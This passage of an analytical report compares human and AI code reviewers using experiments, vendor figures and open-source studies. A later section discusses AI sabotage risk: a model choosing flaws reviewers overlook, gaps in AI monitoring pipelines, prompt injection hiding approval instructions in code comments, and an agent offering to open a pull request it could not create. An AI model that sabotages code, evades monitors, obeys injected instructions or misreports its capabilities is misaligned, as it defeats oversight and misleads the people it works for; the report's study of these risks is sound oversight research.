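A more recent experiment, on legal documents, had better results. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, so the company that sued wins without a contest. Court staff are supposed to check first that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 randomly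 chosen requests. The court had granted all of them, although six had faults that should have prevented a judgment.

The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. For each of seven requirements, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages from the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three trained annotators.

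On average, students judged about 88% of requirements correctly without the assistant and 94% with it. They also spent 26% less time on each requirement. The reduction was statistically significant for five of the seven requirements, where it ranged from 24% to 34%. Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well students detected defects, because nearly all of the requirements were satisfied. A student who marked everything "satisfied" without opening a file would also have scored about 94%. Detection can be measured only on the few cases with defects. The counts below are calculated from Worledge and colleagues' percentages.

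| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

The other two requirements had no defects. The overall detection rate rose from 75% to 84%, but six of the eight additional finds concerned a single requirement. On the other four requirements with defects, students found 56 of 71 defects without help and 58 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some cases were counted more than once because several students reviewed them, so there were fewer than 89 separate defects. When a student ran out of time, the software marked the unanswered requirements as satisfied, so some of the unaided students' misses may have been requirements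 they never reached.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer mistaken objections, which fell from roughly 130 to roughly 70 across the five requirements in the table. This matters to a court that has to deal with those objections, but it doesn't show that the assistant would stop many more bad judgments. Court staff have less time than the students and object far less often, so their detection might improve more. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

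The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that unaided students got right. The aided students were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and slightly less accurate on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues did not show that the advantage was statistically significant.

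The task may explain why the students did better than Tufano's developers. The assistant gave an answer on every requirement, including those it marked as satisfied, and supplied a quotation that the student could check in seconds. An AI code reviewer normally comments only where it finds a problem. When it leaves no comment on a line, it may have checked the line and found no problem, or it may have overlooked the line, and the engineer has no quotation to check.

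### Hundreds of other experiments

In many other kinds of work, people with AI help also do better than people alone but worse than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

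Much depended on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
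| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as an engineer does when approving a change. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If this holds for code, an engineer's final say will start to reduce accuracy once AI reviewers become clearly better than the engineer.

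This may not transfer so neatly to code review. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, so a person could only accept the AI's answer or replace it. A code reviewer can keep everything on the AI's list and add to it. In open-ended tasks, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this result was uncertain. The students in the court experiment also seem to be an exception. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, but having a student make the final decision did no obvious harm.

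The comparison with "the better of the two" is also a little unfair to combinations, because researchers know which did better only after the experiment. When the two results are close, luck has probably raised the higher one.

The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

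Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. In code review, the AI might check every change for missing input validation while the engineer judges whether the change does what customers need. The finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Whether confidence tracked accuracy

Tufano's developers gave little sign of knowing when their own reviews were weak, which would have let them ask a colleague to look again. Those with the complete review reported nearly all of the planted problems, twice the share that unaided developers found, but their average confidence was only 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence comes from understanding the program, and that a list of problems doesn't provide that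 understanding. More experienced developers were more confident, by about a quarter of a point for every ten years of experience, but were no more likely to find the planted problems.

The law students rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 2.2 points more confident, but the difference in confidence was again small enough to be chance. They didn't become much more confident than their results justified.

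These group averages don't show whether individual reviewers were more confident in the judgments they got right. A team would need to know that before using confidence to decide which approvals to check again. For now, an engineer's confidence after reading an AI review gives the team little reason to skip a second check.

### Who should look first

All three experiments on AI-assisted review described above compared reviews that started with the AI's output to reviews by people working alone. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving AI help. Ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, each reviewed two real pull requests with an assistant running on OpenAI's o4-mini. For one, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it only answered the developer's questions.

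Developers generally preferred the AI to go first, especially when a change was large or the code was unfamiliar. Some preferred help on request when they knew the code well. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't measure how many defects reviewers found, so the arrangement developers preferred could be the one that catches fewer. One developer worried that "maybe I could miss something else, because I would focus on those improvements." Another thought the AI would most help colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it, plausibly because reviewers who find almost nothing alone would miss little by focusing on the AI's suggestions.

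In a third arrangement, the engineer reviews the change first and sees the AI's comments afterward. One of the WirelessCar developers suggested this, and Tufano and colleagues recommend it, though they accept that it won't save time. Their experiment didn't test this order, so their recommendation is an inference from what happened when the AI reviewed first.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much the order of review might matter. It assumes that 20% of changes are faulty, that every arrangement rejects 10% of the sound ones, and that the AI finds 70% of the faulty ones. It also assumes that an engineer working alone finds half of the faulty changes, and that one working with the AI keeps all of its correct findings. The last assumption is that an anchored engineer finds 14% of the faulty changes the AI missed, as in the rough calculation from Tufano's experiment, while an engineer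 who looks first finds 30% of them, as in the earlier example of correlated reviewers.

| Arrangement | Faulty changes missed | Risk in an approved change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 50% | 12.2% |
| AI alone | 30% | 7.7% |
| AI first, then engineer | 26% | 6.7% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 21% | 5.5% |

On these assumptions, adding a good AI reviewer matters much more than who reviews first, but having the engineer look first still removes nearly a fifth of the remaining risk. That advantage would shrink if engineers were less careful because they knew an AI would check after them. People who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked found fewer of the defects it had missed than people who worked alone, and expecting a later check might have a similar effect. A team could find out by hiding the AI's comments from a random half of its reviewers until they submit their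 own, then comparing how many seeded defects each half catches.

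## What developers and projects report about AI reviewers in use

OpenAI and Anthropic run AI reviewers on all or nearly all of their own pull requests, and both have published figures on how their engineers respond. Unlike most experiments, these figures describe real work on real code. But both companies sell these reviewers, and most of the figures count comments rather than defects.

### Why OpenAI gave up some detection

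Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss some defects so that engineers would keep using it. Their expected-benefit formula, introduced earlier, also shows how likely a finding must be to be right before it is worth reporting. A finding breaks even when

P(correct) = (C(human verification) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm)).

With the times in the earlier example (10 minutes to check a finding, 5 more for a false alarm and an hour to repair a real defect later), the reviewer should report any finding with more than a 23% chance of being right (15/65). If the defect would take up a 40-hour week, the threshold drops to 0.6%. A misspelt comment that would take up a minute of someone's time isn't worth reporting even if the finding is certain, because checking it takes 10 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typing errors in a personal research notebook,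 and they let each team adjust how much the reviewer reports.

A reviewer that followed this rule exactly would not report a possible one-hour defect if it estimated a 20% chance that the defect was real. An engineer who sees no comments therefore can't conclude that the AI reviewer found nothing suspicious. OpenAI uses more sensitive checks when it trains models to write code, because false alarms matter less in training. A detection rate measured for those checks wouldn't apply to the reviewer that engineers use.

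### Comments that led to changes

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex agent had written entirely. The author changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

None of these percentages is a detection rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that 64% of the pull requests Codex wrote received no comment, but not how many of those were faulty. The 46% is closer to precision, since it covers only problems that the reviewer raised. It is still a rough measure, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, especially when Codex can make the change.

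Trębacz and colleagues consider the two rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer is not much weaker on code written by its own underlying model. But if the reviewer missed the same faults as the model that wrote the code, it would not comment on them, and the 46% would not change. A reviewer that found 90% of the defects in AI-written code and one that found 10% could both have 46% of their comments acted on.

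Their test on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found is more informative. They varied how much computing the current reviewer could use to look for those problems. With a small fraction of the computing used by the model that wrote the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems, and extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. However, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster for AI-written code as they reduced the computing. A company that cuts the computing it uses for review because it has so much AI-written code to check could therefore lose the most detection on that code.

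Since an AI reviewer had already found every problem in this test, it can't show how many defects AI reviewers in general overlook.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. They don't say how many fewer, and other things at the company may have changed too. They warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Anthropic's figures

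Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a slower and more expensive tool. Several AI agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The tool doesn't approve changes, so a person still has to approve them.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer. Any reviewer that comments often would produce such an increase, whether or not its comments were useful. The 16% also doesn't show how well human reviewers caught problems, because that depends on how many changes had one. Commenting on 16% could have been a good result if only 20% of the changes had a real problem, but it was a poor one if 60% did.

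Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This figure probably overstates the tool's precision, because engineers can ignore a finding they disagree with instead of marking it. If they mark only one wrong finding in ten, the true share of wrong findings could be close to 10%. The figure also doesn't measure how many defects the tool missed, since engineers can only mark the findings it reported.

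The tool reported problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems per change, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. That is fewer than 7.5 findings per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. As with the human reviewers at Cisco, the lower rate in large changes could mean either that they had fewer defects per line or that the tool missed more of them.

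The tool's miss rate matters more if people no longer look for the same faults. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, which describes the same kind of multi-agent review, the human reviewer of most pull requests now skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes the AI has already checked whether the code works. A team that reviews this way will catch few functional defects that its AI reviewer misses.

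One of Anthropic's figures comes close to a detection rate. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that an AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before release (*When AI builds itself*, 2026).

These bugs had already escaped the company's other checks, so they were probably harder to find than the average defect. The result is an estimate of what AI review would have added to those checks, not of its detection rate on all defects. The best AI reviewer in CRBugBench caught 64% of escaped bugs, about twice this share, though the bugs and tools were different. If the AI reviewer in the earlier calculation caught only a third of the faulty changes that a person had approved, the remaining risk would be about 9% instead of 5%.

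### Which suggestions developers adopt

Outsiders can count what happens to AI suggestions in open-source projects without relying on the vendors. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. They looked at comments that included replacement code, and counted a suggestion as adopted if the next version of the code moved closer to it and the change survived in the merged code. The counts of adopted suggestions below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

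| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | 56.5% (about 14,500) | 16.6% (about 14,600) |
| Not adopted | About 11,200 | About 73,400 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Defect suggestions adopted | 53.7% (about 330) | 16.7% (about 5,500) |

Developers were more than three times as likely to adopt a suggestion from a person as one from an AI reviewer. But the AI reviewers made so many more suggestions that about the same number of theirs ended up in the code. Developers didn't adopt some 73,000 of the AI reviewers' suggestions.

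The last two rows, where AI reviewers look much better at finding defects, leave out most of what human reviewers do. Human reviewers included replacement code in only about a fifth of their conversations. They often ask a question or describe a problem instead, and the table doesn't count defects they point out that way.

Some AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt still pointed to problems worth fixing. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that someone had replied to. In 24% of cases, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. In 28.7% the suggested code was incorrect, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the issue. If the 24% share held for all unadopted suggestions, about 37% of AI suggestions would have led to a fix of some kind, rather than the 17% that were adopted. It may not hold, because most AI comments receive no reply,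 and people may ignore the worst ones.

Zhong and colleagues' broader measure, which is closer to OpenAI's, counts any related change that survived in the merged code, whether or not the author used the suggested code. By that measure, about 31% of the conversations that AI reviewers started led to a change, still well below OpenAI's 46% and 53%. OpenAI may have a better reviewer, or its engineers may be more willing to act on a company tool. OpenAI also doesn't say that a change has to survive until the merge to count.

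Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. That is only about a fifth of a comment more per conversation, on an average of 1.76, so it is weak evidence of closer scrutiny. Some of the discussion was also wasted effort. In one case, a reviewer asked an AI agent to split up its change, and the agent offered to open a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

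### A company that made developers label every comment

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) report a far higher acceptance rate in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, a study of three software projects at Beko, a home appliance manufacturer that had introduced an AI reviewer running on GPT-4. Developers had to label each of the reviewer's comments before they could merge. They labelled 73.8% of the 1,408 comments "resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had implemented the suggestion.

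Some of those labels are doubtful. They imply that developers implemented about 1,040 suggestions, but the researchers counted only 157 sets of further edits after review comments, including comments from human reviewers. Each set would have had to address between six and seven AI suggestions on average. That is possible, since one set of edits can fix several things, but Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have chosen "resolved" when another label would have been correct.

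With the AI reviewer in use, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It fell by about half in one of the three projects, so other factors evidently affected it too. Human reviewers wrote an average of 0.31 comments per pull request before the change and 0.28 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI reviewer averaged 3.65.

The AI reviewer didn't noticeably reduce the number of human comments, but that doesn't show whether people read the code less carefully. One of the 22 developers who answered a survey worried that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." Counts of accepted comments wouldn't reveal this, because they leave out defects that neither the AI nor the person mentioned.

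The reviewer at Beko was also a much lighter tool than Anthropic's. It cost an average of $0.48 per pull request, about a thirtieth of the low end of Anthropic's price range. Its results are a poor guide to what current reviewers find.

### Faster decisions and familiar reviewers

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studies whole projects rather than single comments. It covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects, from the time when only people and simpler tools reviewed code to the arrival of AI agents that can explore a project and run its tools.

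Decisions came faster in most of these projects once AI agents took part. In projects that had made little use of earlier AI reviewers and then adopted AI agents quickly, the time to a decision fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4 days per thousand lines of changed code. The time did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

To judge quality, the researchers looked for six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that took longer than two days. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of the pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78% to 94% of those in most arrangements that involved AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, which applies when the same reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs the same AI reviewer on every change will trigger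 this sign every time, however good the review is, so the higher rates are weak evidence that AI made review worse.

Relying on one AI reviewer could still be a weakness, since it may keep missing the same faults. But the researchers measured the review process and didn't count missed faults, so the study can't show whether the faster reviews let more through.

The human part of a review can become very small. When an AI agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change. That person may have been right, but the approval added little independent evidence that the fix worked.

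### Human review as evidence of safety

AI developers also cite human review when they argue that their own models are safe to use. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine the company's work. One safeguard it lists is human review of code before it enters the company's shared code bases. This review covers most of the nontrivial code that Anthropic uses directly to develop its models or run its infrastructure, and some research code. The entry doesn't include an estimate of how often reviewers miss problems.

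The omission matters because the reviewers are increasingly checking the work of the model whose safety is in question. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The experiments on human reviewers can't fill the gap either, because they mostly used honest mistakes. A capable model that sabotaged code could choose flaws that reviewers tend to overlook, so reviewers could miss sabotage considerably more often than honest mistakes.

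Anthropic also uses older Claude models to run or score some of its safety tests, and says that it trusts them primarily because of "dozens of hours of human review of their outputs." The number of hours measures the effort put into the review, but how much trust the review justifies depends on how often the reviewers noticed a wrong score. Anthropic gives no such figure with the claim.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually has to ask before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic considers this human check weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thinks this is probably because almost none of the commands people see are malicious, so they stop being careful. This resembles the prevalence effect in searches of luggage images. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

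The report does include detection rates for an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions in records of Claude Code sessions. It caught 91% of 187 artificial sessions with subtle attacks, and 98% to 100% of two smaller sets from outside researchers. It also caught all five real sessions that Anthropic had edited to include an attack. The edited sessions are probably the most realistic, but catching all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%, because a supervisor with that rate would still catch all five about 5% of the time.

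Those rates apply only to the supervisor, which is one step in a longer process. It checks at least 10% of code edits and commands for most employees, and raises about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model, which Anthropic did not include in the test, filters out common false alarms. A researcher then reads AI-written summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts a week. An attack could be missed because the supervisor never checked it, the second model filtered it out, or the researcher didn't recognise it from the summary. Anthropic's test did not measure how often any of these happens.

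Anthropic also lists circumstances in which the report's argument might no longer hold. One is that models do nearly all the important work in a critical area of safety or security research, and no human experts routinely review it "in enough depth to be able to spot serious issues sufficiently often." This condition is sensible but hard to apply without a measured miss rate and some idea of how often is sufficient.

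Human involvement may already be falling. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it used the model with "less frequent human-interaction" than earlier ones because the model had been unusually reliable. In Lijo's analysis, a better author justifies less checking, provided the reviewer has judged the author's error rate correctly.

The same update describes four exercises in which Anthropic tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic could test its human reviewers similarly, by seeding defects and removing them before they reach the shared code.

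## Whether the ordinary human reviewer is the right standard

A company that measured how often its engineers miss defects could require AI-assisted oversight to do at least as well. The argument for this standard is that companies already release software on the approval of engineers who, judging by the experiments, miss about half of the defects, and customers mostly accept the result. If an AI reviewer checks the same submissions, misses no more of the faulty changes and rejects no more of the sound ones, a change it approves is no more likely to be faulty than one an engineer approves. Anyone satisfied with the engineer's approval should therefore be satisfied with the AI's.

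The arithmetic behind this is correct. The risk in an approved change depends on the base rate, the miss rate and the false alarm rate, whoever reviews it. A stricter standard can also make software worse. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes are faulty, engineers miss half of them and an AI reviewer misses 40%. A company that refuses to use the AI until it misses only 10% will let 10 faulty changes through instead of 8 while it waits.

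However, the argument depends on the submissions, the mix of errors and everything else around the review staying the same. Most objections to the standard are that one of these changes.

### A case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argues in a June 2026 paper that AI agents can already serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than people, and that mandatory human review of routine changes is no longer worthwhile. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

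Monperrus relies on *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) for the premise that people rarely catch deep errors, but that paper counts review comments and doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. He also cites it for his claim that engineers rubber-stamp AI-written code, although it appeared years before AI agents were opening pull requests. Czerwonka and colleagues asked whether every change deserves the same review and wanted teams to apply the practice more precisely. They didn't propose dropping review, so their paper supports only the part of Monperrus's plan that matches the review to the risk.

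Another premise is that AI reviewers already write comments as well as trained people do. He cites two papers for this. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), one of the two, introduced a model called CodeReviewer. Six programmers scored comments on 100 changes the researchers had selected for quality. CodeReviewer's comments averaged 3.6 out of 5 for informativeness and 3.2 for relevance, ahead of three other models. The programmers also scored the original human comments, but the results list only the models' scores. In a separate test, CodeReviewer picked out 66% of the changes that needed comments or updates. The correct answers came from past pull requests, so this test can't show whether the model or the original reviewers would find more defects.

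Monperrus attributes the other paper, *Automated Code Review in Practice*, to Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn. A search for that title found only the Beko study by Cihan and colleagues, which doesn't compare the AI's detection rate with a person's.

His remaining evidence on capability is mostly about writing code. He points out that agents now solve most of the problems in SWE-bench, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. He could still be right about review, because AI reviewers have improved a lot since 2022. The best one in CRBugBench found most of the bugs that people had missed, but the best reviewer of the Django patches accepted nearly half of the faulty ones.

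He also doesn't supply the numbers his cost argument needs. He says that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and cites the Google study, but Sadowski and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 hours a week there, which is 8% of a 40-hour week. He also calls AI reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Anthropic's take about 20 minutes, and repeated reviews by the same model evidently differ, since combining three of them found more bugs in CRBugBench than one did.

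A rough calculation suggests when Monperrus is right. Suppose a change approved by an AI reviewer still has a 7.7% chance of being faulty, as in the earlier example of an AI reviewing alone. An engineer who would catch 30% of the faulty changes the AI missed will stop a fault in about 2.3% of the changes they read. If each reading takes 30 minutes, it saves time overall only when an escaped fault would waste more than about 22 hours. If the engineer catches just 14%, the threshold is about 46 hours. On these assumptions, Monperrus is right about changes where a fault would waste an afternoon, but wrong about those where it would waste a week or two. The calculation leaves out any other benefits to the team of having an engineer read the code.

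### Severe defects behind a good average

An AI reviewer can miss fewer defects than a person and still do more damage. These figures are invented.

| | Person misses | AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minor defects | 38 (42%) | 30 (33%) |
| 10 severe defects | 2 (20%) | 5 (50%) |
| All 100 defects | 40 (40%) | 35 (35%) |

The AI's overall miss rate is five points better than the standard requires. But if a minor defect takes an hour to repair later and a severe one takes 40, the person's misses take 118 hours to repair and the AI's take 230. The AI's misses take less total time only if a severe defect takes less than about 2.7 times as long to repair as a minor one.

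The best reply is that this is an objection to averages. The company can require the AI to do at least as well as people on severe defects alone, and this AI will fail that requirement. This works in principle, but the test needs far more than ten severe defects. If two reviewers both truly missed 35% of severe defects, the numbers they missed on a test with ten such defects would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

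The direction of the difference in practice is unclear. In CRBugBench, people seemed relatively worse than AI at catching severe bugs, but that result could have come from how the benchmark counted bugs.

### Blind spots and attacks

The AI reviewer may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code. Monperrus accepts that this can happen when both come from the same model family. He suggests running several independent agents, requiring them to agree before a change merges, and using specialised models for security. But models from different companies missed many of the same bugs in CRBugBench, so his remedy may help less than he hopes.

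If an AI reviewer shares a blind spot with the author of the code, it will miss more of that author's faults, so a test on code by the same author should reveal the problem. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 40% of the faulty changes written by people and 60% of those written by its own underlying model. It may meet the human standard on people's code but fail it on the model's. The company would be misled only if it tested the reviewer on one kind of code and used it on the other.

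This reply fails when AI systems also compile the reference standard, the list of defects used to score reviewers. Suppose some code contains 100 defects, and neither those systems nor the AI reviewer can detect 20 of them. The AI reviewer also misses 32 of the other 80, and people miss 40% of both groups. The AI reviewer and people would then both score a 40% miss rate against the reference standard. But the AI reviewer would have missed 52 of the 100 defects, and people would have missed 40.

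| | AI reviewer misses | Human reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 defects in the reference standard | 32 (40%) | 32 (40%) |
| The 20 defects left out of it | 20 (100%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 defects | 52 (52%) | 40 (40%) |

The researchers would report a tie. They might even count the 12 additional defects that people found as false alarms. To avoid this, they need a source of truth that doesn't depend on similar models, such as seeded defects, experts' judgments or failures in use.

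An AI reviewer could match people in a test that uses only honest mistakes and still do much worse against an attacker. Monperrus acknowledges that someone could hide instructions in a comment or a variable name, telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. This is called prompt injection, and he says no defence fully solves it. An attacker who finds wording that works may be able to reuse it on every project with the same reviewer.

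People fall for deception too, and a test of reviewers can include malicious changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that AI companies instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of their research environment and record how often their oversight catches it. The paper cautions that a sandbox is less realistic than production and that the result won't show how often an AI would attempt sabotage unprompted. Companies should report this result separately from the miss rate on ordinary bugs, because catching most bugs doesn't make up for approving a backdoor.

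### Confidence that doesn't come from review

Engineers trust a colleague's code for reasons that have little to do with its reviewer. They know how the colleague's earlier changes turned out, they can ask what a line is for, and the colleague must deal with the consequences if the code fails. Automated tests have usually checked the code too. If AI systems replace both the author and the reviewer, and only the reviewer's error rate stays the same, there may be less reason for confidence.

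The size of this effect depends on how often the submitted changes are faulty. With the 40% miss rate used earlier, an approved change has a 2.3% chance of being faulty if it comes from a colleague whose changes are faulty 5% of the time, and a 10% chance if it comes from an AI agent whose changes are faulty 20% of the time. To bring the agent's figure down to 2.3%, its reviewer would have to miss no more than about 8% of the faulty changes.

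Agents can also have lower fault rates than people. If only 2% of an agent's changes were faulty, its unreviewed changes would carry less risk than the colleague's approved ones. Agents build up a track record quickly because they write so much code, although a company has to start counting again when it changes the model. A company can also keep running tests, but they provide weaker evidence if the agent wrote them, because the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and its tests.

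Accountability is harder to replace, but its contribution is often unclear. Making someone answer for faults lowers the risk only if that person takes more care beforehand, or if the company learns from finding out who was responsible. Monperrus thinks that ethical questions should be addressed when setting requirements and monitoring after release, and that existing procedures can govern AI approval as they govern other automated checks. Someone must still decide when the AI may approve changes, and that person could take responsibility for its overall record.

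The human reviewer's understanding of the code is a more serious loss. Agarwal and colleagues collected writing by practitioners, who disagree about whether human review is still necessary. Some warn of "cognitive debt", which builds up as developers stop acquiring the understanding that review once required. An AI reviewer could match human reviewers on every error rate and still leave a team with nobody who understands the program well enough to repair it in an emergency.

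Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations and summaries whenever a change merges. These would help engineers who read them, but nobody would have to read them. He concedes that teams could lose informal conversations that pass on knowledge, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for the loss. Both would use up some of the engineers' time saved by ending review.

### Which human reviewer?

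Average miss rates differed so much between experiments that "the ordinary human reviewer" isn't a fixed standard. An AI with a 45% miss rate would do better than Myers's participants but worse than the Bosch pairs. Chan and colleagues warn that people's skills differ and that human performance is harder to reproduce than an AI system's. They advise anyone who compares the two to state how skilled the human participants were.

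The standard also depends on reviewers' time and workload, which creates a perverse incentive, because a company can lower the standard by overworking its engineers. In the search-law example, cutting each review from 30 minutes to 10 raised the miss rate from 40% to 74%. An AI reviewer that misses 60% would fail when compared with the reviewers who had 30 minutes but pass when compared with those who had 10.

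The overworked engineer is the right comparison for a team that must decide now whether to switch, because that engineer would otherwise do the review. With the same base rate and false alarm rate as in that example, switching lowers the risk in an approved change from 17% to about 14%. But the risk was 10% before the workload tripled, so customers used to that level would still be worse off.

The comparison with people can therefore only help a team choose between two available reviewers. Customers need to know how much risk remains, and how much they can accept depends on how badly a fault would harm them. A photo-sharing service might reasonably accept a 10% chance that an approved change has some fault, while a maker of insulin pumps could not, even if its engineers had never done any better.

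At the same miss rate, more faults reach customers as the volume of code grows. Chan and colleagues use "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. Even with an AI reviewer as accurate as a person, this gap could grow if agents produce more work or make more consequential decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also sets no miss rate or false alarm rate for human reviewers. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the risks. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article comes closest to a numerical standard for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone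 acts on it, although both can still overlook the same error.

Article 15 requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but neither it nor Article 14 requires anyone to state the accuracy of the people overseeing the system. Tools for writing or reviewing ordinary software wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 is more useful here as a sign of what legislators thought they could specify than as a rule for code review.

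### A fair comparison

A company that wants to compare AI and human reviewers should give both the same changes, including some without defects, from the code base where it plans to use the AI. It should hide who wrote each change by removing names, agent labels and recognisable summaries. Reviewers could guess the author afterward to test whether the hiding worked. The human reviewers should have their usual time, and the AI should run at the setting the company intends to pay for.

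False alarm rates have to match because any reviewer can catch more faults by objecting more often. If a reviewer with a 40% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate starts rejecting, at random, a quarter of the changes they would have approved, their miss rate falls to 30% without any gain in skill, while their false alarm rate rises to 32.5%. If the company can adjust how readily the AI objects, it should do so before the test, using a separate set of changes, until the AI rejects about as many sound changes as people do.

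The company should also count how many defects both the human and AI reviewers miss. Suppose people miss 40 of 100 defects, and two AI reviewers each miss 40 as well. The two AIs are equally good as replacements for a person, but their value as an additional check depends on which defects they miss. If the first AI misses the same 40 as the people, it will add nothing to a human review. If the second shares only 16 misses with the people, using it alongside them could leave just 16 defects undetected.

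The test should show that the AI isn't much worse than people. Failing to find a statistically significant difference isn't enough. Suppose people miss 20 of 50 defects and an AI misses 27 of another 50. The AI missed 14 percentage points more, and the data are compatible with a true gap of over 30 points. But because the difference isn't statistically significant, a careless writer could call the two equivalent.

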